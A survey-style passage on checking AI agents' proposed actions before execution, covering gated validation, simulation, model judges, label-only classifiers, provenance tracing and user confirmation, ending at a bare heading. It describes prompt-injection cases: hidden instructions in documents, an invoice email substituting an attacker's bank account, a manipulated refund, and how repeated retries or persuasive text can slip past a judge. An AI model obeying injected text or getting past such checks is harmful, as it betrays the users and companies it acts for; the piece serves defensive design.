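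In a trial with four language models, the gate rejected 16 of 40 proposals for handling a disruption partway through a plan. It accepted no invalid changes, although "invalid" here means breaking the gate's own rules. In a local test, the gate reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%, which is a small loss if a wrong action would do serious harm.

### Requiring evidence from a trusted log

Some actions need proof that they are justified. Suppose the shop refunds a lamp only after the customer returns it. The customer may say the lamp is in the mail, and the model may write "item returned" in its explanation, but the check should accept only a warehouse scan as proof. It should also match the scan to the lamp, because the model could cite a real scan of something else.

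ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) uses this approach in industrial plants. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of gates that an action has to pass. An action that fails any gate gets no overall score, so a good explanation can't make up for missing evidence. The gates don't use a language model as the main judge. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) applied the gates to a simulated acetone plant in a comparison of five ways to validate a model's actions.

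In that plant, software logs measurements, alarms and pump status. A chain of hashes links the log entries, which makes later tampering easy to detect. The table shows what each gate would require if the model proposed opening a valve to release gas from the reactor.

| Gate | What it tests | What the proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The form of the record | All the required fields and valid references |
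| T1 | The evidence | Relevant pressure data from the trusted log |
| T2 | The hazard | A statement of the danger, such as high pressure |
| T3 | Authority and procedure | Permission in the current operating mode, the required steps and a recovery plan |
| T4 | The predicted consequences | A 30-minute simulation that stays within the safety limits |

The model's diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. If the model diagnoses a failed pump, the proposal must still cite the pump's status in the log. Misra and colleagues argue that evidence is trustworthy because of its source, not because a model labels it so.

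The gates can also pass cautious proposals. If a sensor seems unreliable, the model can propose checking it, waiting or calling a person. In one ADMITBench case, the model doesn't have the authority to act, and the right response is to refer the decision to someone who does.

Part of T3 duplicates a policy engine, since it checks whether the agent has permission. The rest checks more than permission, such as whether someone has verified a measurement before the model changes a setting that relies on it. But an action can pass T0 to T3 and still make the fault worse, because none of those gates predicts the action's effects.

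### Predicting the result

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes symbolic checks from simulation. A symbolic check uses a description of the plant to test whether the equipment in a proposal exists, whether the plant can move from its current state to the proposed one, and whether the right valves and pumps would be on. These checks require almost no computation, but unlike simulation, they don't show how temperatures and pressures would change.

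Suppose a reactor is too hot and the model proposes a lower target temperature. The target is within the permitted range and the temperature controller is working, so a symbolic check accepts it. But the cooling valve is already fully open, so the controller can't provide more cooling and the reactor will never reach the target. A simulation would show this within its first few simulated minutes. The model could then propose reducing the flow of material into the reactor, which lowers the need for cooling.

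A simulation-based validator copies the current state of the plant into a software model called a digital twin, applies the proposed action and calculates what happens next. ADMIT's T4 gate does this twice, once with the action and once without it. It then compares how close the plant comes to its safety limits. For a variable with an upper limit, the margin is:

*margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)*

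The margin is 1 when the variable is normal, 0 when it reaches the limit, and negative beyond it. For a lower limit, the formula uses the distance above the limit instead. The plant's margin at any moment is the smallest one among all the variables. T4 finds the lowest point this reaches during the 30 minutes, and rejects the action in either of two cases:

- the plant crosses a safety limit
- *lowest margin with the action < lowest margin without it − 0.2*

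The pressure in one part of the simulated plant is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant shuts down at 1.35 bar. Suppose pressure is the variable closest to its limit and would peak at 1.14 bar without any action. The lowest margin is then (1.35 − 1.14) / 0.35, or 0.60. T4 would accept an action that raised the peak to 1.20 bar, which would reduce the margin to 0.43. It would reject an action that raised the peak to 1.23 bar, which would reduce the margin to 0.34, even though the pressure would stay well below 1.35 bar.

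T4 can also reject an action that would have helped. Suppose the plant will shut down in 10 minutes without any action and in 25 minutes with the proposed one. The extra time could let an operator fix the fault, but T4 rejects the action because the plant still crosses a limit within half an hour. Vyas and Mercangöz also tested a digital-twin validator that can choose a proposal that delays the shutdown if none restores normal operation. It then schedules another decision 10 minutes later.

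Few companies have a digital twin, but many can simulate an action in simpler ways. If a model proposes cancelling all of a shop's orders that have been pending since March, the shop can make the change inside a database transaction, count the affected orders, and undo it. If the user was talking about a handful of orders and the count is 12,000, something is wrong. Similarly, a calendar program can work out who would receive an invitation before it sends one. These tests show only the effects inside the system that runs them, so the database count won't show that a separate program emails every customer whose order the shop cancels.

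Simulation usually takes much longer than a symbolic check, so Vyas and colleagues suggest allowing only a few retries. With so few retries, specific error messages matter even more. Ideally, they include the limit, the equipment and the size of the problem.

### Incomplete rules, outdated records and inaccurate simulators

Critics and supporters of this approach agree that a rule catches only the errors its author thought of. Chang and Geng acknowledge that dangers outside Mnemosyne's rules go undetected, and Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect safety limits can produce misleading verdicts in ADMITBench. Writing the rules is also a lot of work. Vyas and colleagues expect the main burden of deploying their system to be collecting and organizing knowledge about each plant. People also still have to review what software extracts from safety documents.

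Supporters reply that developers don't have to write most of the rules by hand. In Mnemosyne, some rules follow automatically from information the application already has, such as the state changes it permits and the dependencies between records. Developers declare other rules as data, such as how recent a fact has to be. Only a small minority need custom code, such as the capacity limit of a particular operation. But Chang and Geng built their software around these rules, and a company with an old, disorganized database would probably have to write more of them by hand.

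A missing rule is at least easy to add once someone discovers the problem. If the shop finds that its agent has refunded gift cards, it can add a rule and run it on every proposal from the past year to see which verdicts change, including any legitimate refunds the rule would have blocked. RouteBR stores the model's proposals, so engineers can test new rules without calling the model again.

Outdated records are harder to deal with. Mnemosyne can establish that a proposal matches its records, but Chang and Geng don't claim that the records match the physical world. If the airline cancelled the flight a minute ago and hasn't told anyone, the gate will approve the hotel. The application can reduce the risk by giving each fact an expiry time and checking with the airline again just before it books. Some risk remains because the application can lock its own records but not the airline's. A model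 judge wouldn't remove that risk, because it would read the same outdated record.

A simulator may differ from the real system. Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment can't show how much this matters, because their digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current state. In a real plant, a faulty sensor could give the simulation the wrong starting point, and worn equipment might not behave as the model predicts.

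A simulator can be useful even if its predicted temperatures are a few degrees off, because it can still correctly predict that a fully open valve won't provide more cooling. Comparing the action with doing nothing also helps, because some of the simulator's errors affect both predictions and cancel out. They don't cancel out when T4 tests whether the plant crosses a limit, so engineers may want to set that limit more cautiously in the simulation.

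The simulation also covers only a fixed 30 minutes, so it can miss trouble that an action causes later. ADMITBench at least prevents the model from choosing a shorter period that would hide a delayed problem. For slow changes, Vyas and colleagues recommend continuing to compare the plant with the prediction after the action starts. If the two diverge, an operator may still have time to intervene. That works for a temperature that changes over an hour, but not for an email or a bank transfer that nobody can take back.

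## The case for a second model as judge

A customer writes, "Please refund the blue lamp, not the one I got for my sister." She has bought two lamps, and the blue one is order 48213. If the model picks the other lamp, order 48231, and copies its price of $58 from the record, the proposal can pass every check described so far. Only her message shows that it's wrong. Supporters of a model judge argue that such cases are common because people make requests in ordinary language, with exceptions and vague references. They also argue that only a language model can compare such a request with a proposed action.

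Advocates of a second model add that no set of rules can anticipate every request. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, a user asks an agent to summarize her calendar and the agent proposes sending an email. The agent has permission to send email, and on another day she might want it to. A rule author would have to work out in advance which tools suit which requests, however users phrase them, while a judge model needs only the request and the proposed action.

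A second call to a model may catch what the first one got wrong, because judging a proposal can be easier than making one. The proposing model has to choose a tool, find the order and fill in every argument, while the judge answers one question about a finished proposal. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. GPT-4o completed 61.0% of a set of multi-step tasks without help. When it judged its own attempts at the same kind of task, it recognized 96.7% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures. However, the judge had the advantage of seeing what the tools had returned.

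### Building a judge

The developer first decides what to show the judge. Google's judge receives the user's prompt, the conversation so far, the list of tools, the company's rules and the proposed call. In the lamp example, the shop would also have to look up what each order contains, because the number 48231 doesn't show what was ordered. The shop should probably leave out the proposing model's explanation, which is likely to repeat any mistake in the proposal.

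Google Cloud cuts off the description of a tool parameter after 300 characters, so the judge doesn't see any condition stated after that point.

The judge also needs written criteria. Google Cloud recommends exact limits and the tool's own field names. A rule that caps `duration_hours` at 72 works better than one that says servers should run for "a reasonable amount of time" because it leaves little to interpret. For each task, Gecko instead has a model turn the user's request and the company's policy into a new checklist, usually of four to eight results to verify. For a refund, cancellation or other change to data, the checklist must include a check that the action affected only what the user asked for. The model writes the checklist without seeing the current attempt, so it can't adjust the criteria to fit that attempt.

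The verdict should have a fixed structure. For the wrong lamp, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "verdict": "deny",
  "criterion": "order_matches_request",
  "reason": "The customer asked for the blue lamp. Order 48231 is a green lamp."
}
```

The application checks the judge's output against a schema, as it would any other model output. The schema might allow three verdicts: "allow", "deny" and "unsure". Engineers can count how many denials each criterion causes.

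An uncertain verdict and a missing one call for different responses. If the judge can't determine which lamp the customer meant, the agent can ask her, which takes a few seconds. If the judge times out or returns something unreadable, the application must either block the action or let it through unchecked. Google's judge returns only "allow" or "deny", so it can't indicate uncertainty. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* gives a sample setup with `failOpen` set to false, which blocks the action if the gateway can't reach the judge.

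### Gecko's validator

Gecko lets a model test its tool calls before it uses the real tools. Code first checks each call against the schema, then a helper model looks for errors that the schema can't catch. For example, a stock-price tool's schema may accept any text as a company's symbol, even though the tool's description asks for a ticker such as AAPL. "Apple Inc." passes the schema check, but the helper model should reject it.

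The helper model's instructions tell it to skip type checks, enforce any format given in a description, and use common sense about ranges, such as expecting an interest rate to be between 0 and 1. It should treat examples in a description as illustrations, so "internship" is acceptable where the examples are "full-time" and "part-time". It returns true or false with a short error message, which must not suggest the correct value, so that the proposing model has to work out the value again instead of copying the helper model's guess.

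Instructions for a model can contain mistakes, just as code can. In one of Gecko's examples, a clock hour should be between 0 and 12, which would rule out 15 in a tool that uses 24-hour time.

If the helper model is uncertain, its instructions tell it to treat the argument as valid. Zhang and colleagues tested three helper models on single calls:

| Helper model | Correct arguments accepted | Schema errors caught | Errors of meaning caught |
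|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The validator made no false rejections but missed roughly a third of the errors of meaning. An instruction to accept doubtful arguments would produce this pattern, although Zhang and colleagues didn't report testing the opposite instruction. Accepting doubtful arguments makes sense in a rehearsal, where a mistake does no harm and a false rejection could lead the model to change a correct value, but less so immediately before a real refund.

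It's also unclear whether this validator could catch the wrong lamp. The paper's main text lists the user's task as an input to the validator, but the appendix lists only the call and its schema. From those alone, a model can detect that "Apple Inc." isn't a ticker, but not that the user asked about Microsoft.

Gecko simulates each tool's response and keeps a running description of what has changed. A second judge then uses the checklist to compare the whole attempt with the request. If the attempt fails, the proposing model tries again, up to three times. If an attempt passes, Gecko gives the plan to the agent that uses the real tools. If none passes, the agent goes ahead without a plan, so Gecko improves proposals but doesn't block bad ones.

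With Gecko, GPT-4o's success rate on the multi-step tasks rose from 61.0% to 72.0%. Removing only the argument checks, including those made by code, lowered it to 70.5%, while removing only the checklist judge lowered it to 61.5%, eliminating almost all of the gain. In this test, comparing the whole attempt with the request helped far more than checking arguments one at a time.

The newer GPT-5.5 improved from 60.0% to 65.5% on the same tasks, and from 85.5% to 87.9% on a set of airline and retail tasks. When Zhang and colleagues put all of Gecko's work into a single prompt, GPT-4o scored 58.0%, worse than with no help, which suggests that developers should give each part of the job its own call. The extra calls take time. On simple single-call tasks, allowing three retries raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.50%, but the average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds.

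### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, a commercial product in preview, judge each tool call that an agent's model proposes and can block it. Google calls the component that does this a policy engine, but it relies on a language model and checks both plausibility and permission.

A gateway intercepts the model's response and sends the proposed call to the judge with the conversation and the company's rules. The judge first checks whether the call matches what the user asked for. This user-intent check is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. The judge then checks the call against the company's plain-English rules, such as one that forbids automatic refunds above $75. If the call fails either check, the gateway removes it and gives the agent a denial message instead.

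Google gives the judge the plain-English rules as written each time instead of translating them into a formal policy language. A compliance team can therefore change a rule without asking engineers to redeploy the agent.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes three examples from Google. All involve a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's one rule is that quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com until they are released.

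- The agent proposes emailing the results to the company's controller. The judge allows it.
- The agent proposes emailing them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The judge denies this because it breaks the rule.
- The agent reads a planning document in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts, and it proposes deleting them. The judge denies this because the user never asked for it.

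An ordinary policy engine could handle the first two if it had the recipients' addresses and a record of which files contained unreleased results. The third is the best argument for a judge. The agent has permission to delete drafts, and the rule about earnings doesn't mention deletion, so only the user's request shows that the action is wrong.

Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warned that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommended trying the policies in dry run mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything, and using them alongside other controls. She also noted that the judge relies on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so if a rule depends on the date of the earnings release, the developer has to put that date in the agent's instructions.

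The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. According to Google Cloud, a streamed call produces either an error or no verdict. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could disable the check without noticing.

### Using a model only to assign labels

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from Gecko's, gives the model a narrower job. It describes each proposed call with a set of labels, and code decides whether to allow the call. Code also assigns most of the labels, such as whether a tool deletes data. The model assigns only the labels that require understanding text, and it must choose each from a fixed list.

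For example, the model labels a calendar entry's content as tied to the user's task, similar to an injected instruction, or unrelated. Code then blocks the entry unless its content is tied to the task. The model also labels an argument's role, such as payee or meeting participant, and where its value came from. The model never decides whether to allow the call. MetaPermit, described earlier, divides the work similarly.

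Fixed labels make the rules much easier to test. Before deployment, a program called Z3 searches every combination of labels for one that would break a stated safety requirement. Nobody could do that for a judge that reads free text. Fixed labels also limit the effect of a persuasive email, which might make the model choose the wrong label but can't create a new one.

A wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision. ActGov's tests don't show how often this happens, because they measure the whole system rather than the accuracy of the labels.

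The researchers tested ActGov with four models on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which attackers had planted instructions in material such as emails and web pages. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 6.9% of cases on AgentDojo and 3.6% to 11.1% on AgentDyn. With ActGov, none succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn. With ActGov, the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks in most cases. When there was no attack, DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 87.8% to 75.5% on AgentDojo and from 76.7% to 60.0% on AgentDyn.

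Those results used rules developed for the same set of tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the tasks. In the reverse test, it completed 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either test, but ActGov's rules blocked most of the legitimate work that their training examples hadn't covered. This supports the argument that people can't write rules in advance for every request.

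### A model and two sets of rules, given the same facts

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three ways to decide whether a tool call suits a task: a logic program, ordinary code with handwritten checks, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All three received the same structured facts about what each tool does and what the task permits.

The comparison used 20 scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. In one type of workflow the researchers wanted to block, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each step is acceptable on its own, but together they could send private records to an outside service. All three evaluators got all 20 scenarios right. Because the test was small and the researchers had designed the scenarios and rules together, they treat the result as a sign that each evaluator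 follows the rules correctly, not as a prediction of its performance in a real company.

They then removed the explicit rules and the table of risky combinations from the model's prompt but kept the facts. The model got 15 of 20 scenarios right. The published scores imply that 14 scenarios should have been blocked and six allowed. The model blocked four of those six and allowed one it should have blocked. A program that blocked everything would have scored 14, only one fewer than the model without the rules.

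The handwritten code also got worse without its rules, scoring 16 without the rules about combinations of steps and 12 after further cuts. The rules therefore mattered more than the choice of evaluator. Where a company already has clear rules and structured facts, code can apply them as well as a model can, without the roughly 3,300 tokens a model uses for each decision. But the evaluators never had to interpret a request like the one about the blue lamp, and a judge should help most with requests of that kind.

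The researchers also tested whether each evaluator could spot malicious tools before anyone used them. Given only the tools' descriptions, the model rejected none of the eight malicious tools but warned about five. The logic program rejected five, but it also rejected five of the eight harmless tools. An application that blocks only on an outright "deny" would have ignored the model's warnings.

### Errors that the proposer and the judge share

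The most serious objection is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If a model takes "next Friday" to mean the Friday of this week, a judge running on the same model probably will too. It will then approve the wrong date with a sensible explanation.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. A judge that misses 12.5% of errors, regardless of type, lets about six through. But if 20 of the 50 result from a misreading that the judge shares, it misses all 20 and 12.5% of the other 30. About 24 wrong proposals then get through, four times as many. A test with randomly planted errors might never reveal this difference.

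Gecko normally uses the same model to propose and to judge. This is reasonable in an experiment, because a stronger judge would make it hard to tell whether the improvement came from Gecko or from the better model. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the judge's misses came from errors it shared with the proposer.

The usual way to address shared errors is to use a different model as the judge. In Gecko, replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the checklist judge lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, so the judge doesn't have to be as strong as the proposer. But the two models come from the same company and may have learned similar habits. The test also measured overall success, not how often both models made the same errors.

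A different model won't help if both models lack the same fact. If the customer writes only "the lamp", both models may assume she means the one she ordered most recently. Giving the judge the contents of both orders, and letting it answer "unsure", would help more than changing the model. To choose between judges, the shop should test them on mistakes its own agent has made, because the judge will have to catch mistakes like those.

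### Verdicts that vary

Unlike code, a model may give different verdicts on the same proposal. To reduce this variation, Ravindran and Deochake set their model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. Clear criteria also help, but a new version of the judge may still apply an old rule differently.

Inconsistency is particularly risky if the agent can try again. Suppose a judge rejects a bad refund 90% of the time, and each verdict is independent. If the agent proposes the refund five times, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The application can reject identical retries by storing each denial with a hash of the proposal. A proposal with a slightly different amount would have a new hash, so the application should also limit the number of attempts per request.

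The shop could ask the judge several times and take a majority vote. That reduces random variation but not consistent errors, because a judge that misreads "next Friday" will usually misread it every time. The shop can also catch changes between judge versions by running each new version on a saved set of past proposals with known answers.

### Persuasive text

Any text the judge reads can influence its verdict. An example from Google Cloud's documentation shows this happening without an attack. A company's rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user tells the agent that her manager has approved a $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation mentions an approval.

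Google presents this as the correct result, but the judge's only evidence is the user's claim. A lookup in the company's approval system would show whether that claim is true. The same problem arises with emails, documents and web pages, whose authors may be strangers with a reason to influence the verdict.

One way to protect the judge from hidden instructions is to give it less untrusted text. In Google's Chrome browser, a judge called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the Gemini agent's actions match the user's intent. According to Android Central's *Google’s new model stops Gemini from going rogue in Chrome*, the critic receives a structured description of the action and none of the web page's content. Instructions hidden on the page therefore can't reach it directly.

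Because the judge can't read the page, it can't find out that a button labeled "Continue" also buys travel insurance. The description may still include values that the agent copied from the page, so some untrusted text could reach the judge. The shop could show its judge only the customer's message, the three fields of the proposal and the item names from its own database.

The other reply is to have hard rules override the judge. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells an agent to refund $10,000. Google designed the system on the assumption that someone may manipulate the model, so code outside the model enforces transaction limits before anything changes in the database. By contrast, Google's documentation for its semantic governance policies includes a plain-English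 rule limiting refunds to $80. Code can compare two numbers perfectly, so there's little reason to leave that limit to a judge alone.

Google also combines models and fixed rules in its Gemini agent. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules restrict which links the agent can open, because no detector catches every injected instruction. A separate model evaluates proposed actions, and the system is designed to ask the user to confirm high-impact actions before it takes them.

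So the shop's judge can block a refund but can never approve one that the other checks have rejected. Even if an attacker gets the judge to allow everything, refunds can't exceed $100, go to anyone but the original payer, or involve another customer's order. The $58 refund for the wrong lamp is within those limits, so the shop depends on the judge to catch it.

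## The case for tracing where each value came from

In an invented example, a company asks its agent to pay a paper supplier's latest invoice. The invoice arrived by email and is for $3,180, which matches the purchase order. A note at the bottom says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The model proposes paying $3,180 to the new account. The account number has the right length and valid check digits, suppliers do sometimes change banks, and company policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to this supplier. But a criminal intercepted the email and added the note with his own account number.

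Supporters of provenance checks argue that the application should check whether the account number came from a source allowed to set that field, rather than whether it looks right, because a criminal can make a wrong number look right. The application accepts account numbers only from the company's register of suppliers' bank details. This one came from an email, so the application rejects the payment without having to decide whether the email is genuine.

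A program could also catch this payment by comparing the account number with the register, if someone had thought to write that comparison. A provenance check is stricter by default, because it allows each field only a short list of sources and rejects all others, including ones nobody foresaw. It therefore covers a number the model made up as well as one a criminal supplied. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, lists both as ways a legitimate tool can become unsafe.

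The check would also reject the correct account number if the model had copied it from the email. This does little harm, because the model can get the same number from the register. If the supplier really has changed banks, someone has to update the register before the company can pay, ideally after calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

### Different fields, different sources

An application can't block every action that untrusted text has influenced, because some legitimate tasks depend on that text. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A check that treats the whole tool call as one unit must either block the email she asked for or allow it and risk that instructions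 hidden in the page send it to an attacker.

The PACT system gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. The web page is trusted enough to supply content but not a target. When the agent combines several values, the result keeps the full list of sources and takes the lowest trust level among them.

Fan and colleagues compared PACT with simplified versions of other defenses on 17 scenarios, and gave every system the correct provenance for each value. PACT blocked all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions. A simplified version of CaMeL, which judges whole calls, also blocked all the attacks but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions.

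### How Context-to-Execution Integrity works

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a stricter system, CXI, which also checks whether the agent has authority to make the call. CXI separates trusted sources, such as the user's request and the company's policies, from anything an attacker could influence, such as emails and web pages. A field is protected if it helps determine what the tool does. In the payment example, the supplier, amount and account are protected, but a memo that the bank only displays is not.

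CXI first canonicalises the proposal and creates a manifest, which lists the exact action, the person it is for, the current state of the records and the version of the policy. Every later approval includes a hash of this manifest, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different action.

It then builds a provenance map, which lists everything that may have influenced each field, including sources other than the one the value was copied from. For example, if an email leads the model to pick a different supplier in the register, the map lists both the register, where the supplier's number came from, and the email, which influenced the choice.

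For each protected field, CXI asks whether every listed source is allowed to influence the field, and whether at least one of them authorizes the value. If *P(f)* is the set of sources for field *f*, CXI accepts value *v* only if:

*every source in P(f) may influence f, and some source in P(f) authorizes v for f*

The user's request to pay the paper supplier is allowed to influence the account number, because it determines whose account the agent looks up, but the register entry is what authorizes the specific number. The email must not influence or authorize it.

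Some values have to come from untrusted text, so CXI allows exceptions that it calls typed releases. Trusted code checks a value and releases it for one field only. For the payment, code could check the invoice amount against the purchase order and release that amount for the amount field, but the invoice still couldn't set the account number. CXI also lets an agent copy untrusted text into a field like the memo, but the text gains no authority. If another agent later reads the memo and acts on it, CXI treats the text as untrusted again.

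| Field | Proposed value | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The paper supplier | User's request and register | Accept |
| Amount | $3,180 | Invoice, which code has matched to the purchase order | Accept |
| Account | The new number | Email | Reject |
| Memo | "March invoice" | Email | Accept as text only |

One rejected field stops the payment. If the model proposes it again with the account number from the register, all four fields pass.

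Some arguments, such as database commands and changes to code, need another check because the tool interprets them. For a code change, CXI authorizes an exact set of edits to an exact version of the files, so the same edits to another version need new authorization.

Finally, CXI checks whether the call should happen. The agent needs a separate permission that covers this operation and sets limits on things such as retries and timing. CXI marks the permission as used just before the tool runs. Suppose the criminal emails again to say that the payment failed and ask the company to repeat it. Every field in the second payment could be correct, but the company authorized only one payment, so CXI rejects it.

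CXI fails closed. It rejects an action if a protected field's provenance is missing or out of date, if the policy doesn't classify a field, if a release was meant for another field, or if anything changes after the check. It also rejects a protected value that software has automatically repaired, unless the new value gets its own authorization.

### What the experiments found

Santos-Grueiro first compared CXI with a schema check on 192 cases, mostly about the risks of coding agents. The schema check alone allowed untrusted text to set protected fields, and the rate of unauthorized execution was 100%. CXI reduced that rate to zero while still allowing all the legitimate actions.

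In a live test, agents worked on 400 tasks in code repositories. No unauthorized action ran, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Another 73 failed because the model's output didn't parse, and 61 because the proposed change never received authorization. In the remaining 35, an authorized action ran but didn't complete the task.

Agents also safely completed 199 of 720 episodes on AgentDojo, the set of tasks with planted attacks that ActGov's developers used. Those episodes span six test conditions, so the result isn't a success rate for CXI. Under the conditions that used CXI's full checks, 204 actions ran and none were unauthorized.

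The lack of unauthorized actions is partly by design, because CXI blocks whatever its policy defines as unauthorized, so a comparison with simpler checks is more informative. In a test with 20 attacks, Santos-Grueiro's approximation of PACT's argument checks stopped 12 and CXI stopped all 20. Some of the eight attacks that the approximation missed succeeded because it didn't check whether the call should happen. Both systems allowed all six legitimate actions.

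When an attack offered unauthorized values, the models proposed them in 196 of 300 cases in one test. Adding the rules for each field to the prompt reduced this to 67, which still leaves many for the gate to stop.

These results come from a single-author preprint and depend on policies that classify every field correctly. An audit of policies covering 149 fields across 24 tools initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious. Some policies accepted approvals written in ordinary language, which an attacker could easily imitate. A company that adopted CXI would have to write and audit policies for its own tools and ensure that no tool could bypass the gate.

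### Asking the user to authorize a value

The simplest way to authorize a value is to show it to the user and ask her to confirm it. If she confirms the new account number, that confirmation becomes the source that authorizes it. This protects her only if she notices when the number is wrong, and experiments with online banking suggest that people often don't.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examines banks that ask customers to approve each transfer through a separate channel. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants used a simulated bank that texted them the destination account number and a code to approve the transfer. The attack succeeded in 21% of cases when the researchers changed five or more digits of the account number, and in 61% when they changed only one.

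In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online-banking customers to pay two invoices and secretly replaced the account number in the second payment. The confirmation page also showed the false number. Many participants checked the payment against that page instead of the invoice, and most didn't check at all. A user who compares an agent's proposal with the agent's own summary could make the same mistake.

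More information can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent proposes sending `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

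| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who sees one bad payment a year may pay less attention.

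A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new display found agents' errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Asking the user about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant would rather do a task than check every step of it. The application should therefore ask only about important values that no other source can authorize, and it should say where each one came from. "This account number came from an email and differs from the one on file" gives the user a reason to look closely that the number alone would not.

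### Summaries and calculations

It is easy to trace where a value came from when an agent copies it, but much harder when a model summarizes five emails and later takes a number from the summary. The application can't determine which email the number came from or whether the model changed it.

The cautious solution is to assume that every source the model read influenced everything it wrote. CXI and PACT both carry sources forward this way. In CXI, if an untrusted email contains the word "approved", a summary that repeats the word doesn't count as an approval. When Fan and colleagues stopped PACT from tracking sources across steps, it blocked 80% of attacks in a controlled test, down from 100%. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 without the links between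 files.

This caution can block legitimate work, because after a long conversation almost every value may have an untrusted source in its history. Calculated values cause a similar problem. If the user asks the agent to pay the total of three invoices, that total may not appear in any source. Code can add the three authorized amounts and record where the result came from. But no simple calculation gives the right amount for a partial refund offered as an apology, so someone would have to authorize the model's choice.

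The application also needs to find out what influenced each value. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, have the agent report the sources of each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. They don't fully trust these reports, so they combine them with patterns from past runs, a list of known values and, in doubtful cases, a model judge. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, their system blocked 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

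PACT looks for exact matches between arguments and sources, then uses rules and a model to classify the rest. On 20 real tools, it identified the provenance correctly 77.4% of the time and the argument's role 87.1% of the time. In AgentDojo tests with the three strongest models, PACT blocked every attack, but the agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% without a defense. PACT's perfect score in the 17 scenarios therefore depended on provenance information that would be hard to get in a real application.

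CXI can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling the model's input. It can generate each protected field separately, giving the model only the sources allowed to set that field. The model would then fill in the account number without receiving the email. If the company uses a model through another firm's service, it can record what it sent but not how the model used it.

### Requests that leave the choice to the model

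"Pay the bill" is ambiguous if the user has received several bills, and Sequeira and Iqbal exclude such requests from the problem they try to solve. They also criticize existing tests for using prompts that leave sensitive values entirely to untrusted material, as when a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in an email. A strict provenance check would block the user's request, while a looser one would let the email's author choose what the agent does.

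In the shop's refund example, whether a rule catches the error depends on how the customer words her request. If she types her order number, a rule that accepts only numbers from her message catches the swapped digits in 48231.

If she writes "the blue lamp", the shop has to accept order numbers from its own database, which contains the orders for both lamps. If the model picks the wrong lamp, a provenance check would still accept the refund, because the order number comes from a trusted source and nothing untrusted influenced the choice. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that an action can have valid authority in every field and still be wrong.

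### When the authorized source is wrong

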